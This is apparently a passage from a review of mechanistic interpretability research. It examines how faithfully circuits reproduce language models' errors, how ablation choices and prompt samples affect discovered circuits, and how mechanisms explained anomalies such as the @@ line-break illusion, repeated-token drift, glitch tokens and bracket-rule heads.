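The most successful repair extended the hand-found circuit. Zhang and colleagues considered 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one attention head at one kind of position, such as the first mention of a name. Their search rewarded error agreement and penalised both large extensions and any loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point. They ended with 63 additions, froze the extended circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

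| Circuit | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Original, with a constant favouring the wrong name | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| Extended | 75.1% | 98.93% |

As a control, the researchers set the constant in the second row so that correct agreement would fall as far as it did in the extended circuit. This reproduced few errors. As a second control, they built random extensions with the same structure, which reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. Adding almost any heads therefore helps somewhat, but random additions account for only about a quarter of the improvement.

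Resample ablation is a further check, because the search had used only mean ablation. Under resample ablation, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 40.9% to 60.9% on the model's errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on its correct answers. Agreement could not have risen on both if the circuit had only become more likely to name the wrong person.

The extended circuit is still far from complete. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the researchers had intended to allow. In the main test, the circuit's answer differed from the model's on 332 prompts, of which the model got 56 wrong and about 276 right, whereas the empty claim would have been wrong about only 225.

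### Two computations the circuit leaves out

The extension reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed, and the researchers traced how it did so. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one, then puts more weight on positions whose keys better match the query. The restored heads affected both the queries and the keys.

One group of them carries information about the object that changes hands, such as the bone in the example about Sara and Courtney. This object has no role in the original account of the circuit. In the extended circuit, this information alters how the S-inhibition heads read the signal that marks the repeated name. This changes the queries of the name movers, which attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. When the researchers inserted only the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the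 model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

They also replaced the added heads' input at the object's position with the input those heads would have received if the object had been a snack, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, though the experiment does not show which property of a bone or a snack matters.

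The other computation affects the keys. Five heads in the first layer act at the position of the correct name, and later MLPs transform these heads' output there. The name movers then retrieve the correct name less strongly, while the heads that suppress the correct answer retrieve it more strongly. Copying only these changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, and copying the keys from any other position reproduced none.

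These results suggest that many of the errors come from the circuit's own heads rather than from a separate mechanism that occasionally interrupts the circuit. The heads seem to produce these errors when they receive information that mean ablation had averaged away. If the same heads produce the successes and the failures, an account of their inputs that leaves out the object is incomplete for both, even if the circuit was only meant to explain how the model succeeds.

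The tracing covers only errors that the extension had already recovered. It also explains them after the fact, so it has yet to pass a severe test of its own. Researchers could test it severely by using it to predict which changes of object will make the full model switch names in new sentences.

### Worst cases and statistical tests

An earlier study, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), had already found that the object matters. It looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's, measured by KL divergence under resample ablation. It tested a million pairs per task, each made up of a prompt and a second prompt that supplied the substitute activations. The greater-than task gives GPT-2 small a sentence about an event that began in, say, 1732 and asks it to complete the sentence with a later year. In the table, the two prompts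 in a pair share the object and place for indirect object identification, everything except the argument names for docstrings, and the event and century for greater-than.

| Task | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring completion | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 |

For indirect object identification, the largest divergence between the circuit and the model was more than 15 standard deviations above the average. The inputs with the highest divergence looked ordinary, but they mentioned kisses and necklaces unusually often. The two researchers guessed that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. Zhang and colleagues replaced a bone with a snack, and their result supports the idea that the object matters. It gives little support to the romantic explanation, since a bone is not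 very romantic.

Their worst cases also include the opposite of the failure Zhang and colleagues studied. In a sentence where Jacob gave a necklace after a fun time with Stephen, the model correctly chose "Stephen" but the circuit strongly preferred "Jacob". An extension that recovers the model's errors might not fix such cases.

Worst-case searches are good at exposing a weak circuit. They are less suited to comparing circuits, because each circuit has its own worst inputs, whereas the model's errors are the same whichever circuit is tested. However, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show that bounding nearly the worst case takes only 1,049 random inputs. With that many, the divergence at the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% probability.

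Statisticians have also tested circuits without looking at particular inputs. Claudia Shi and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the inputs and lower on the other half.
- **Independence.** Once researchers remove the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
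- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers have added.

Two circuits that programmers had built into tiny transformers passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the last two, and the docstring circuit passed only the last. The circuits for greater-than and indirect object identification failed all three, but both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

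The equivalence test can reject a circuit that never changes an answer but always scores slightly below the model. It could also pass a circuit that errs on completely different prompts from the model, as long as the circuit scores higher than the model about half the time. Passing either the equivalence or the independence test means only that the researchers failed to find a difference. They did not measure how often the tests would miss one, so the severity of a pass is unknown.

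Miller and colleagues explain why all of these results depend on the method of ablation. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated in the same way. For indirect object identification, they think the fairest test would ablate single connections at specific positions, since Wang and colleagues described their circuit in those terms. On that test, the circuit's median score was well above 100%. Averaging each prompt's percentage also gave much higher scores than dividing one average by the other.

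They also examined a tiny transformer whose program they knew. One connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The correct circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but can omit it under resample ablation, which replaces the information with an identical copy. Whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors can likewise depend on the ablation method.

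*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several members of Zhang's group, tested whether faithfulness scores at least identify the better of two circuits. It compared circuits of equal size from four automated methods. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often. Geng and colleagues suspect that ablation feeds the remaining components unfamiliar inputs, which some circuits tolerate better than others. When they restored certain signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 selected mistaken rankings reversed.

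However, the study measures agreement across all prompts together, and the published indirect object circuit passes with 99.0%. The study used 100 test prompts per task. If GPT-2 small errs on these as rarely as it did in the earlier study, it gets about one wrong, and the empty claim that it always answers correctly would score as well as the circuit. The study is good evidence that faithfulness is an unreliable guide to overall agreement, but it provides little evidence about which circuits reproduce the model's errors.

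### Circuits that change with the prompts

Error agreement belongs to a particular circuit, and automated searches may return a different one when researchers change the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 random samples from the same set of prompts, with replacement, and ran the search again on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits' sets of connections, $E_1$ and $E_2$, by the Jaccard index:

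$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Over three tasks and three models, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561, which means that two circuits of the same size would share about 72% of their connections. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the model on 44% of inputs. Rewording the prompts had a smaller effect, with an overlap of 0.799 and disagreement on 15% of inputs.

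Part of the instability comes from the shortcuts that automated methods use to save computing time. But when Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of each connection exactly, that effect still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its average. They tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across such samples exceeds 0.8. Their index counts every connection equally, so a circuit could score low even if a core of its connections were stable.

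Other results support a less pessimistic reading. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits varied when researchers made different defensible choices, but less than random circuits of the same size did (0.27 against 0.42 on its instability measure). *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reduced the variation with a modified version of EAP-IG that was about as faithful as the original. It also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so a search over all 15 templates for indirect object identification may mix several mechanisms.

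A circuit's components can change while its algorithm stays the same, as happened during training in a study of the Pythia language models cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model's errors could help show whether circuits found from different samples carry out the same algorithm. If they do, they should mostly make the same mistakes, and if they make different ones, at least some of them misrepresent the model.

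In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address the instability by running the search on many random subsets of the data and keeping only the components it selects almost every time. With high confidence, the resulting circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to a stated number of examples. For indirect object identification, this gave a circuit with 58% fewer connections and the same accuracy.

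A circuit can be accurate at a task without agreeing with the model. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the full network named 78% of the objects correctly and the certified circuits 95%. Anani and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it may be one for someone who wants a compact classifier. But it is a reason for caution if the aim is to explain the network, because the network was wrong on 22% of the photographs and the circuits on only 5%, so the circuits can have reproduced at most 23% of the network's errors.

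## Explanations that predicted or explained odd behaviour

Researchers can use a mechanism to predict odd behaviour that nobody has seen, or to explain odd behaviour they already know about. How strongly the result supports the mechanism depends on whether they derived the behaviour from the mechanism or found it by searching, whether they already knew about it, whether they could have predicted it from a rival explanation too, and what control they ran. The most detailed example concerns how a language model breaks lines of text.

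### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline character whenever the next word would not fit. People can see how much room is left, but a language model receives only a list of tokens, not labelled with their lengths.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability. In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the last one has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten more characters including its space and full stop, so the model should predict a newline.

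Their account of the mechanism has four steps:

1. Counting heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters have passed since the last newline.
2. At each newline, the model estimates the width of the line that has just ended. It seems to use a similar method, with partly different heads.
3. Boundary heads compare the two numbers. Each attends to the previous newline when the count is a certain distance below the width.
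4. Late layers compare the space left with the length of the likely next word, and raise the newline's logit if the word is too long.

One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters are left, because its output is similar with 5 and with 17. After finding the first such head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others to resolve the ambiguity.

The model represents the character count as a position on a curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between the average activations for different counts. When the researchers replaced the activations for a count of 42 with the average for another count, the model's newline prediction changed. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation, but it does not show how the counting heads produce it.

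Each counting head has its own range. For the first *s* tokens after a newline, it attends only to the newline, which serves as an "attention sink", a token that absorbs attention the head is not using elsewhere. It then spreads its attention over up to *r* recent tokens. The average token is about four characters long, so the head's output corresponds to roughly

$$4s \ \text{characters (all attention on the newline)}, \qquad 4(s + r) \ \text{characters (none on the newline)}$$

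with a correction if the tokens in its range are unusually long or short. A head with *s* = 5 and *r* = 10, for example, would indicate about 20 characters early in a line and 60 later on. One such head gives a crude estimate, but five in the first layer together account for 93% of the variation in the true count. Eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

#### The @@ illusion

If the heads find the start of a line by attending to the newline, the model should miscount when another token draws their attention. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such tokens by examining the same heads on a wider range of text. In git diffs, which list the changes to a file, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to "@@", a marker after which it can make sense to restart the count.

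They then inserted @@ into the aluminum passage, where it has no meaning, without changing the length of the line. The model had given the newline a probability of 0.79. The insertion disrupted this prediction, and the heads now divided their attention between the newline and @@.

To test whether any meaningless pair of characters would have the same effect, the researchers inserted 180 two-character strings at the same positions, half of them a doubled character. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction, and doubled characters were no more disruptive than mixed ones. Seven strings had a large effect: @@, >>, }}, ||, ;|, two backticks, and a backtick followed by a comma.

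An arbitrary pair therefore had only about a 4% chance of causing a large disruption. But @@ comes from code, so it was not an arbitrary choice, and most of the other disruptive strings also look like code or separators. An alternative explanation is that such symbols make the model treat the passage as code, where lines often end well short of any fixed width. This would predict disruption from much the same strings without any role for the counting heads.

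Strings that distracted the attention heads more also tended to disrupt the newline prediction more, which favours the counting account. This is only a correlation, and code-like strings might have both effects independently. Researchers could check by inserting @@ while holding the heads' attention to its original pattern. If the distraction caused the error, the newline prediction should then recover.

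The other finding is harder to reconcile with the rival explanation. When the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter, @@ also distorted its answer, regardless of the order in which they listed the choices. If the text after @@ was longer than the other line, the model called the other line shorter. A model that measures a line from @@ should answer this way, but mistaking the passage for code would not explain the answer.

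Gurnee and colleagues found the string @@ by search but predicted its effect from the mechanism. The effect is use-novel evidence, because they did not use it to build their account of the heads. However, they predicted only that @@ would disrupt the newline, not what the model would output instead. A more exact prediction would require knowing how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, which they left open. If the model takes the longest width, an @@ in one of those lines should hardly matter, but if it averages the most recent widths, an @@ in the latest line should matter most. Moving @@ from line to line could help distinguish these possibilities.

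The counting account could also be tested on other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several models with public weights, but in none of them were the curves clearest in the first two layers, where Haiku's counting heads are. Newline accuracy on lines of 150 characters ranged from 12–20% for GPT-2 models to 78% for Google's Gemma-2 9B. T-Tech did not test the illusion. The counting account implies that @@ should have little effect on models that barely count and a larger effect on models that count well and have learned from git diffs.

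### Endlessly repeated words

Attention sinks also help explain an older anomaly. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues described how some language models, when asked to repeat a word many times, eventually drift into unrelated text, which can include passages memorised from their training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this behaviour to how models detect the first token of a text.

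In Meta's LLaMA-2, heads in the first layer usually attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which marks it as first. One or two neurons in the next layer respond to this mark by making the token's activations very large, and later layers then attend heavily to it.

A long run of one word produces the same mark by accident. If *k* ordinary tokens precede *n* copies of a word and a head weights them all equally, the ordinary tokens' share of its attention is

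$$\frac{k}{k+n}$$

If a head attends equally to 5 ordinary tokens and 500 copies of a word, the ordinary tokens receive about 1% of its attention. The rest goes to identical tokens, so the head's output is almost the same as if the word had stood alone. Yona and colleagues prove that for any word, the two cases become indistinguishable as the number of copies grows, even when the weights are unequal. The number of repetitions needed to produce a sink ranged from about 450 in LLaMA-1 to 4,000 in a version of Llama 3.

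Setting the responsible neurons to zero shrank the unusually large activations for both the first token and the repeated ones. A patch that holds one neuron at its normal value for every token after the first stopped the model from drifting in two LLaMA-1 examples. The patch changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points in each of three models. A rival explanation, that models behave erratically on long repetitions because they rarely see them in training, may be true, but it gives no reason to expect that changing a single neuron would help.

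Predicting something new is more informative than explaining the drift, which researchers already knew about. Yona and colleagues found that different first-layer heads in LLaMA-2 mark different groups of tokens. Two different tokens from the same group should therefore cause the same confusion as a repeated token. They tried "Sch" followed by "Com", and "elements" followed by "description". In both cases, the second token's activations became far larger than normal for a token that is not first. The rival explanation gives no reason to expect this when no token repeats.

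The prediction is only about activations, and the researchers did not measure how often such pairs make a model leak training data. They also found words, including "dust" and "bit", that produced no sink in LLaMA-2 when repeated. The proof concerns what happens as the number of repetitions grows without limit, so these words do not contradict it, but the account cannot yet predict which words will produce a sink at a given length.

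### Repeated names in the indirect object task

Wang and colleagues used their circuit for indirect object identification to design prompts that should make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name. If the model finds the right name by detecting that the other one occurs twice, repeating both names should cause errors. They repeated the right name, Mary, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on standard prompts. Because any extra sentence might have caused errors, they also tried one that mentioned John again instead of Mary. The error rate with that sentence was 0.4%.

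The control rules out sentence length as the cause, but any account in which the model relies on repetition would predict the same results. The results are better evidence for that general idea than for the specific circuit of 26 heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found these prompts without knowing about the circuit. The effect was also smaller than a literal reading of the algorithm implies. A model that discarded every repeated name would have no names left, so it would choose at random and be wrong half the time.

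Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated this discrepancy in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 200 prompts of each kind. The table shows how much Mary's logit exceeded John's on average.

| Times the prompt mentions Mary | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Once (standard) | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

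When a prompt mentions Mary three times and John twice, an algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name should output "John". The model still favoured Mary on average, by odds of more than three to one. The circuit was supposed to implement this algorithm, but it favoured Mary far more strongly than the model did.

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the ablation. On standard prompts, only the second "John" sends important information to the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit includes only that connection. Mean ablation removes the corresponding signal from the second "Mary", so the circuit detects only the repeated "John" and always suppresses that name. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two repeated names.

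They then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. These circuits contained all the original heads, and 85–92% of the connections overlapped, with extra connections from the added names. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This fairly describes the heads, but the simple algorithm of discarding repeated names needs revising, which could not be seen from the circuit's original faithfulness score. A circuit that outperforms its model has the same fault that Zhang and colleagues measured as low error agreement.

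### A feature that looked like a cause

Another explanation of GPT-2 small's errors on this task failed a test in the paper that proposed it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* compared the model's activations on successful and failed prompts, using the 24,576 features of a sparse autoencoder. The feature most strongly associated with failure was 56 times as active on failed prompts, and its automatic label referred to cryptographic keys. It was active almost only when the object being given was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with this object, but on only 19 of the 255 with another object, such as a drink or a book.

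This suggested that the model was confusing door keys with encryption keys, and that the confusion interfered with its choice of name. The study put this explanation through three checks:

- **Ablation.** Removing the feature should have restored the right answers. Instead, the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two.
- **Baseline.** The model's raw activations predicted failure as well as the 100 most relevant features did, with AUROC scores of 0.929 and 0.927.
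- **New samples.** In five random samples of prompts, the failure rate with "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but this feature ranked first in only one.

The anomaly is therefore real, but the proposed cause is not supported. The ablation does not rule out several features or an earlier layer as the cause. There may also be a simpler explanation, because the study counts answers like "the" as errors. The model may often have continued the phrase, as in "the keys to the car", without confusing the names. Reading its answers would show whether the errors were mostly "John", as the original explanation predicts, or "the".

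### Arithmetic by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tried to explain models' arithmetic mistakes with a mechanism they had found for correct answers. They studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B and three other models. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers were enough to produce most correct answers. Each neuron seemed to follow a crude rule. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Other rules depended on whether a number was even or fell within some interval.

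On this account, the model arrives at 158 through the combined effect of many rules, each of which boosts a set of numbers that includes 158. No single neuron computes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other sums.

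To explain the errors, they compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. They first hypothesised that too few rules applied to the sums it got wrong, but on average more rules applied to these than to the sums it got right. Their second hypothesis was that the rules' combined push toward the correct answer was too weak. The data supported this, but the difference between the two groups was slight.

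The second result is weak evidence for the bag of heuristics, because almost any account of these neurons would predict it. When a model gives a wrong answer, something in the model must have supported the correct one less than usual. The analysis also measured only the support for the correct answer, so it cannot explain why the model gave a particular wrong one.

Researchers could test the account more severely by adding up the neurons' contributions to every possible answer and predicting which one the model will give. If the model answered 168 to the sum above, the bag of heuristics could explain it, because 168 is even, ends in 8 and lies between 150 and 180. But subtracting column by column without reducing the tens after borrowing also gives 168. A useful case would be one where the predicted answer is an error that no such slip produces. Nikankin and colleagues built their circuit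 only from sums that the model answered correctly, so the model's errors would be new evidence.

### Glitch tokens

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins reported that certain tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely, for example by failing to repeat the token or responding with insults. Rumbelow and Watkins found these "glitch tokens" by accident while grouping tokens by their embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts tokens. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), explains that some odd tokens kept turning up near the centre of the whole set of embeddings.

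GPT-4 had similar problems. The software developer Simon Willison reports that it read " davidjl", with a leading space, as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string is a single token, and may come from the name of a Reddit user with more than 160,000 posts in a forum for counting.

Developers create a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, separately from the model. According to the accepted explanation, a string may be common enough in the tokenizer's training data to receive its own token but almost absent from the model's, so the model has little chance to learn a useful embedding for it.

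The training explanation accounts for an anomaly that researchers already knew about and also predicts new ones. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) used the weights and tokenizers of many models to look for under-trained tokens. Finding glitches this way is better evidence than explaining the first few, because the search starts from the proposed cause. GlitchMiner, one of the later methods described in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), instead looks for tokens that make a model's next-token predictions most uncertain. It does not assume any pattern in the embeddings, so it could also find glitches that the training explanation misses.

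A rival explanation is that strange strings confuse models however they are divided into tokens. Researchers can test this by splitting the same string into other, well-trained tokens. If the model then handles the string normally, the original token caused the problem, not the string itself. *GlitchPatch* (2026) uses this kind of retokenization to repair the behaviour without changing the model's weights.

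The explanation identifies which tokens are likely to cause trouble, but does not describe what the model then computes. For example, it does not imply that GPT-4 will turn " davidjl" into "jndl". It is therefore a well-supported account of where the anomaly comes from, but only the start of a mechanistic claim.

### Web agents that choose missing buttons

The other cases involve short, simple prompts, but Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic failure in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites, such as finding a particular car for sale. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% were not on the list. It often tried to use a search box that did not exist.

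A simple classifier trained on the model's activations predicted these errors before the model produced a word, with an AUROC of 0.80. Pushing the activations along a direction learned by a similar classifier corrected 85% of the errors but turned 7% of valid actions into errors. If those rates held across the whole data set, the error rate would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. The method worked much less well when the researchers changed the format of the action list, which suggests the direction partly reflected the format.

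Aghzal and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation, which attributed some false statements by language models to MLPs overwhelming the information supplied by attention heads. If that also caused the errors here, weakening certain MLPs and strengthening certain heads should fix them. The best of many combinations fixed only 8.9% of the errors and made 2.4% of valid actions invalid.

They also tried to cause the failure by amplifying individual MLPs. This produced invalid actions, one of which was a meaningless code followed by a string of zeros, whereas the model's natural errors were plausible names such as "Search make, model, or keyword". Comparing the exact errors showed that the intervention had not reproduced the original failure, which counting invalid actions alone would not have revealed.

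The action list clearly influences the model's choice, but the researchers could not identify what in the list leads to an error. When they removed the valid action the model had chosen, the model invented an action in only 38% of cases. They describe their explanation as partial. It predicts when the model is likely to fail and offers a way to intervene, but does not establish how the failure arises.

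### The cases compared

Most of these accounts predicted, at most, that a model would do worse or that certain activations would grow, but two implied a particular answer. If Haiku measures a line from @@, it should call a particular line shorter, and it did. If GPT-2 small suppresses the most repeated name, it should answer "John" when the prompt mentions Mary three times, but on average it favoured Mary.

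| Case | Derived or found by search? | Known beforehand? | Would a rival predict it? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| @@ disrupts line breaks | Effect derived, string found by search | No | Partly: code-like symbols might disrupt wrapping anyway | 180 other strings |
| Long repetition causes drift | Found earlier, then explained | Yes | Yes: such text is rare in training | Disabling or fixing the neurons |
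| Different tokens from one group act like a repetition | Derived | No | Unlikely | Comparison with ordinary tokens |
| Repeating both names causes errors | Derived | No | Yes: any account based on repetition | Extra sentence repeating the other name |
| Three mentions of Mary | Derived, but the prediction failed | No | A rival would have to predict "Mary" | Circuit compared with full model |
| "The keys" causes failures | Found by search | No | Yes: "the keys to the" is a common phrase | Ablation, raw activations, new samples |
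| Arithmetic errors | Existing errors explained | Yes | Yes: almost any account of the neurons | 50 right and 50 wrong answers |
| Glitch tokens | First ones found by search, later ones derived | Only the first ones | Partly: strange strings might confuse models | Splitting the string into other tokens |
| Missing page elements | Existing errors partly explained | Yes | Unclear: the account names no specific mechanism | Valid actions and a new list format |

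## Correct predictions from a wrong or incomplete mechanism

Neptune was close to where Le Verrier said it would be, although the orbit he had calculated was wrong. Similarly, a mechanistic claim can lead to a correct prediction of a model's odd output but be wrong about the components that produce it. Passing even a smoking-gun test therefore leaves some doubt about the mechanism. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case, in which a component that predicted a model's behaviour counteracted that behaviour.

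### Bracket strings that fit two rules

They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets True or False. Let *o(j)* and *c(j)* be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* in a string of length *n*. The training data fitted two rules:

- **Counting.** The string is True if *o(n)* = *c(n)*.
- **Nesting.** The string is True if *o(n)* = *c(n)* and also *o(j)* ≥ *c(j)* at every position *j*, so that no bracket closes before its partner opens.

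Half of the training strings, such as `(())`, satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and the other half, such as `((()`, satisfied neither. A model could therefore label every training string correctly with either rule. To find out which rule each model had learned, Li and colleagues used 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, such as `())(`. These have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest, so the counting rule labels them True and the nesting rule labels them False. Accuracy on these strings means agreement with the nesting rule.

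The models had one to three layers and differed in number of heads, random starting weights, training data order and strength of weight decay (a training penalty on large weights). Each labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the separating strings, 66 models scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%.

Another 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, scored about 55%. They labelled a separating string True if it started with an opening bracket, and about 55% of those strings start with a closing one. This first-symbol rule would get only 75% of familiar strings right, so the models must have been doing something else on those. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

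### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on familiar strings. They looked at attention from the marker that ends the string, where the model produces its label. A violation is a position where *o(j)* < *c(j)*. They called a head hierarchical if it separated violations from other positions, by giving every violation more attention or every violation less, on at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Almost all such heads were of two types:

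- **Violation-detecting heads** attend more to violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend more to violations if the whole string has too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend more to the other positions.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the separating strings by the nesting rule. About a third of the models that labelled most of the strings this way had no hierarchical head, so the method missed them.

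This success is less impressive compared with two simpler predictors, which Li and colleagues also tested on held-out models. The table gives AUROC scores, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

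The training settings predicted the rule best until the researchers tried a combination of depth and weight decay they had not used to fit the predictor. The heads therefore carry information about individual models that the settings do not. But the general statistics that ignore nesting, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, predicted the rule just as well. Understanding what the heads track made the prediction easier to interpret without improving its accuracy.

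To test whether the heads cause the behaviour, Li and colleagues made every head in a model spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Accuracy on the separating strings fell in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help apply the nesting rule, but rose in models with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads were therefore making models follow the nesting rule less well, even though they were more common in models that follow it. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern gave the same result, as did altering one head at a time.

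For this experiment, however, the researchers classified heads by their attention on the separating strings, not on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the separating strings. When the researchers grouped models by their heads' behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to lower accuracy for both types. The presence of heads that worked against the rule still predicted that a model would follow it, since 94% of models with a hierarchical head on the separating strings mostly followed the nesting rule. But the researchers could not have identified the harmful heads from familiar strings alone.

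Ablation on familiar strings would not have revealed them either. It lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and separating strings had a correlation of just 0.24. The correlation may be low partly because accuracy on familiar strings varied so little. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components make up for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

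### The same question in English grammar

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front gives this question, because the two are the same word in the training sentences. They are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

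The researchers looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found at least one in 59 models. The rates they report imply that about 45 of these 59 models favoured the main-clause rule, compared with about 8 of the other 20. Ablating the heads changed accuracy on the separating sentences by less than one percentage point. The presence of these heads therefore predicted the rule moderately well, but the heads seemed to have no part in applying it. Li and colleagues accordingly describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

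### Features that take part in the computation

Other evidence suggests that causes are better predictors. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They used five tasks and changed each task's prompts in two ways that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about prices.

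The method starts from an algorithm that earlier work proposed for the task. For indirect object identification, the algorithm has an internal variable that records whether the answer is the first name or the second. Researchers search for a part of the activations that acts like this variable, copy it from one prompt into another, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm implies. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of copies that have the implied effect.

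Huang and colleagues predicted whether the model would answer a new prompt correctly by copying the variable from that prompt into several familiar ones that the model had answered correctly. If the answers changed as they should, the model had probably computed the variable properly, so they predicted a correct answer to the new prompt. They compared this method, counterfactual simulation, with the model's confidence in its answer and with a classifier trained on the activations at the last token. The table shows AUROC scores for one of the two changes in each task, using the best of several measures of confidence. The model got half of the test prompts wrong.

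| Task and change | Confidence | Last-token classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices: different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Factual recall: different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge: distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following instructions: longer prompts | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

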